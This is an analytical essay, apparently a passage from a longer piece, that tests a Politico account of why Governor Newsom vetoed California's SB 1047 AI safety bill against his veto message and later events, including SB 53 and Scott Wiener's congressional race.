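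Press accounts give other numbers. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, reports an Assembly vote of 49–15, while Bloomberg Law's *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024) reports 41–7. Both put the Senate vote at 29–9. Bloomberg Law's Assembly count seems to have been taken before every member had voted. Wiener's is harder to explain. It would require one member to have switched sides, and the Journal records such switches on other bills that day but none on this one.

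The lobbying failed to stop the bill in the legislature, but it probably had some effect on the votes. The number of senators opposing the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, even though it had been softened in between. By then many opponents had already turned their attention to the governor. On the day the Assembly voted, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a letter to him from eight organizations.

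## How did she explain Newsom's veto, and does the explanation hold?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on a Sunday, one day before his deadline, and White and Korte had published their account of why by the middle of that week. Politico ran it under two headlines, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* and "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill". The second appears with both reporters' names in Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024), a notice from an advocacy group whose director the article quotes.

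White and Korte attribute the veto to Newsom's ties to the tech industry, the state's dependence on taxes from wealthy residents, his presidential hopes, and the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker who represented San Francisco. Their evidence is much better for some of these reasons than for others.

### The evidence for each cause

Newsom's sympathy for the tech industry is the best supported explanation. Jim Wunderman, who leads the Bay Area Council, a business coalition that includes major tech companies, told White and Korte that the governor had "tried really hard to be pro-tech." Newsom had made a similar point that month in a public conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, saying that California dominated AI and that signing the wrong bills could damage its competitive strength. He had also used this argument against limits on self-driving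 trucks. The article mentions his "deep ties" to the industry but gives few details. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Google's founders were on the guest list for his wedding, that Benioff is godfather to his oldest child, and that Ron Conway was one of several tech investors and executives who each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall.

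Newsom hasn't always done what the tech industry wants, though, despite his friends in it. In 2024 he also signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for minors, which Chamber of Progress opposed. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy law that another trade group, NetChoice, sued to block. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't see the governor as too close to tech, but O'Boyle is a lobbyist who had just got the veto he wanted, so he was unlikely to say otherwise.

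The tax argument comes from Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics. She told White and Korte by text message that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the sharpest swings in the state's income tax revenue. The swings are real, and tech share prices can push the state budget into surplus or deficit. But Cutler was inferring how Newsom viewed them, and so were the reporters when they called him "keenly attuned" to the problem. Adam Kovacevich, the head of Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto on similar grounds, telling Pluribus News that the governor was paying attention to the overall state economy.

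Nobody quoted in the article shows that SB 1047 would have cost the state any revenue. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, looked for an effect on share prices and found none. On September 17, the bill's chances on the betting site Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent after Newsom warned publicly that it could have a "chilling effect". Tech shares barely moved that day or on the Monday after the veto. Investors apparently didn't think the bill mattered much to the industry. The tax argument only requires that Newsom worried about the bill's effect, which he may have done anyway.

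Those odds also count against the article's description of the veto as one of Newsom's "least surprising moves of the year." Until mid-September, bettors thought he was almost as likely to sign as not. Days before the veto, he told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, "it depends on who the last person on the call was." If he meant it, the lobbying may have mattered more than his general outlook.

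The evidence that presidential ambition drove the veto is thinner. It rests on Catie Stewart, a political consultant who said that angering tech donors was "a scary thing" for someone considering a run for president. Stewart used to work for Wiener, so she had some reason to prefer an explanation that didn't fault the bill. White and Korte cite nothing Newsom did or said that supports her explanation, which is also hard to test because ambition could have explained a signature just as well. The morning after the veto, Korte and Gardiner (2024) reported in *California wants to lead on AI regulation, just not right now* that about 57 percent of likely voters supported the bill and 15 percent opposed it, according to a poll by the University of Southern California and two other universities. Stewart's explanation works only if Newsom thought that donors would remember the bill and voters wouldn't.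 This is a guess, though a plausible one for a state bill on a technical subject.

Pelosi publicly opposed the bill and praised Newsom on X less than an hour after the veto, but her motive is less clear. White and Korte write that her intervention was "widely seen" as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who wanted her House seat and seemed likely to compete for it with her daughter Christine, a Democratic Party organizer. They quote nobody who saw it that way. Politico's *Scott Wiener made Big Tech big mad* (2024), the October 2 issue of California Playbook, lists Gardiner and Korte in its sign-off. It attributes the same theory to "some Wiener backers" and reports that Christine Pelosi had declined to say whether she was considering a run. The newsletter's wording is the better guide to what the reporters knew. Neither piece has evidence that Pelosi changed Newsom's mind, although White and Korte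 note that the two are close.

### Newsom's stated reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by their size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." He also complained that the bill would hold a large model to strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions", whether or not it handled sensitive data or made important decisions.

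Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

Supporters of the bill thought the objection about size was a pretext. As thezvi pointed out, Newsom had spent September worrying about the bill's effect on innovation and was now rejecting it for leaving small developers alone. A bill that also covered small models would have been even more likely to be vetoed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight relies on anonymous supporters, said that nobody opposed SB 1047 for regulating too few models.

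The charge of pretext is persuasive, partly because of the bill's history. The February text also covered some cheaper models, but Wiener later added the $100 million minimum. Newsom was therefore objecting to a gap in coverage that Wiener had widened while trying to reassure startups.

Newsom's second complaint, about use, is more serious. Some critics of the bill wanted the state to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. This makes sense for discrimination in hiring, where the employer is easy to identify and can be fined, but it works badly for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a terrorist group that adapts one of Meta's downloadable models to build a weapon. The group won't obey California's rules for users, so Meta is the only party the state can usefully regulate.

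Korte and Gardiner's newsletter may contain the best evidence against taking the veto message at face value. Wiener told them that he first heard the governor's criticisms on the day of the veto and would have liked to hear them sooner. Governors often stay out of negotiations over a bill, so silence alone would prove little. But that same weekend Newsom vetoed a bill to require human operators in driverless trucks, and wrote that he had offered several amendments its backers hadn't accepted, according to the Los Angeles Times. His office was evidently willing to negotiate over a tech bill that year. If the size threshold had been the real obstacle, he could have asked Wiener to change it.

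### The replies, and two outside readings

White and Korte quoted Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, who said that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and had signed numerous AI bills that month. He had signed 17, according to Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper whom Roll Call interviewed, or 18, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Many of them concerned deepfakes or required companies to disclose that something was made with AI, and placed little burden on the leading developers. AB 2013 was an exception. It requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it is under copyright, which could help anyone who wants to sue them. Newsom would not have signed it if he simply did what AI companies wanted.

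The other reply came from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. On the day of the veto, Newsom had announced that she would help lead a group of experts on AI "guardrails" with Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, called it "ironic" to give this job to outspoken opponents of the bill and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Li answered that it would be ironic to design safeguards without the people building AI, and that if startup leaders had a conflict of interest, so did the big companies that already had the most say. Her point about startups is fair, but it doesn't address Olle's complaint, which was about Li's position on the bill. White and Korte also don't say who was funding the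 startup. According to an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, it was funded by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was one of the bill's fiercest opponents.

Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, take Newsom at his word rather than looking for a hidden motive, and focus on problems with the bill's design. They think it drew criticism partly because the first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that alarmed open-source developers. By August, they argue, the bill mostly spelled out a duty that companies already had under ordinary negligence law, although it would also have given the state more power to enforce it. This is a useful corrective to White and Korte, who say little about drafting. But Kohler and Klaus were writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank whose president was Cuéllar,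 so they weren't fully independent of Newsom's plans.

*What Gavin Newsom just did to the global AI debate* (Robertson, 2024), another Politico newsletter, used White and Korte's interviews to argue that the people worried about AI catastrophe were losing influence. It quoted Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the veto a major setback for them because the bill "did so relatively little and yet still failed." Hammond feared that California's next attempt would be broader and harsher, like the European Union's AI Act. If Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it covered too few models and ignored their uses, as his message said, then the next bill should cover more models and more uses.

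### What Newsom signed afterwards

The next bill was narrower. Newsom's expert group published a draft in March 2025 and its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. The report recommended that developers be more open about their safety practices, along with whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. The group considered computing power an imperfect way to decide which models to regulate, best used with other measures.

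Wiener built SB 53 along these lines, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All developers of covered models must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully in 2024. SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown capability or outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas a first offense under SB 1047 could have cost a developer $10 million or more.

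Newsom's signing of SB 53 is the strongest evidence for White and Korte's explanation over his own. He had objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a law limited to the largest models would mislead the public, but SB 53 also has no provisions for small, specialized models, and its safety duties don't depend on what a model is used for. The big difference between the two bills is how much they require of the industry. A governor mainly concerned with the burden on California's AI companies would veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53.

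Newsom's message still explains some things that the article doesn't. He promised to work on a law and did. Korte and Gardiner had observed that he often used task forces "to soften the blow of his unpopular vetoes", and they may have been right about his motive here, but the group's report led to legislation within four months. Olle's doubts about it proved too pessimistic. Circumstances in Washington had also changed in the way Newsom had said might justify a state law. Congress still hadn't regulated AI, and Republicans were trying to stop the states from doing so. The Senate rejected one such attempt 99 to 1, according to The New Republic. So he could sign SB 53 without abandoning everything he wrote in 2024, though he would have to abandon the part about size.

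Newsom's record on bills about particular uses of AI is mixed. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted companion chatbots for children, and signed a milder bill on the same subject. The American Spectator's conservative opinion piece *Newsom Goes Easy on AI* attributed that veto to his presidential plans, as Stewart had done with SB 1047. AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's latest bill on automated decisions, would have been the ideal test because it regulated the "critical decision-making" that he had accused SB 1047 of ignoring, but it never reached him. Bauer-Kahan held it back in September 2025, partly because of tech industry objections, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

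The limits on AI in firing and workplace surveillance that Newsom signed in 2026 are better evidence for his stated view. They regulate uses, as he had said the state should. They also came from organized labor, whose leader had complained in 2024 that Newsom was "enamored" with tech, so they don't fit the view that he always sides with Silicon Valley. They fit the theory of presidential ambition well enough, because Democratic candidates need unions, but that theory also explained two vetoes that pleased the tech industry. Since it fits opposite decisions equally well, it doesn't help much to explain either.

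### The contest for Pelosi's seat

The October 2 Playbook is the latest AI item that can be tied to Korte; Politico's same-day news story on the veto circulates without a byline, and Playbook's January 2025 item on AI appeared after she had left. The October issue discussed how the fight might hurt Wiener politically. Arun Rao, an AI project manager at Meta, had written on social media that "the entire tech community" had turned against him. Playbook suggested that Wiener might be losing Conway's support and that venture capitalists with a grudge "could easily dump millions into a House race." Todd David, an adviser to Wiener, disagreed, saying tech leaders had told him they disliked the bill but would go back to supporting Wiener once the fight was over.

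David turned out to be closer to the truth. Wiener launched his campaign two weeks before Pelosi announced her retirement in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pelosi's Retirement Throws Open Race for San Francisco Seat* (2025). He led the June 2026 primary with 41 percent to 28 percent for Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. *Chan and Wiener will face off in November* (2026), from the left-wing local site 48 Hills, called him a corporate Democrat backed by the tech and real estate industries and concluded that "Big Tech money got its way." The site plainly preferred Chan, so its description of Wiener's backers is hostile, but it describes the opposite of the revenge that Playbook had thought possible.

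Christine Pelosi never entered the race. Instead, she announced on November 10, 2025, that she would run for Wiener's state Senate seat, in a campaign that KQED's *Christine Pelosi Eyes Sacramento, Not Congress, in 2028 State Senate Run* describes as aimed at 2028. SFist's *Christine Pelosi Will Not Run for Congress, Will Run for State Senate* (2025) pointed out that Wiener's election to Congress would vacate that seat in January 2027, so by then her daughter's prospects gave Nancy Pelosi a reason to want him to win, but she still endorsed Chan. Wiener beat Chan in November 2026, leading 55.5 to 44.5 percent when she conceded, according to Zhou and Rivano Barros (2026) in *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*.

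The endorsement, which CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) also notes, fits the idea that Pelosi didn't want Wiener to succeed her. It doesn't show that she opposed SB 1047 for that reason two years earlier, when she also had constituents and donors in the AI industry. The "succession battle with the ex-speaker's daughter" that White and Korte expected didn't take place.

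Even less evidence supports the theory, floated by some of the bill's supporters, that Newsom himself wanted to deny Wiener a victory. He did veto two other Wiener bills that weekend, one on speeding alerts in cars and one on prescription drug middlemen. But in 2025 he signed 12 of Wiener's bills, according to KQED's *A San Francisco Political Showdown*. One was SB 53, which gave Wiener an AI safety law about three weeks before he began his campaign for Congress.
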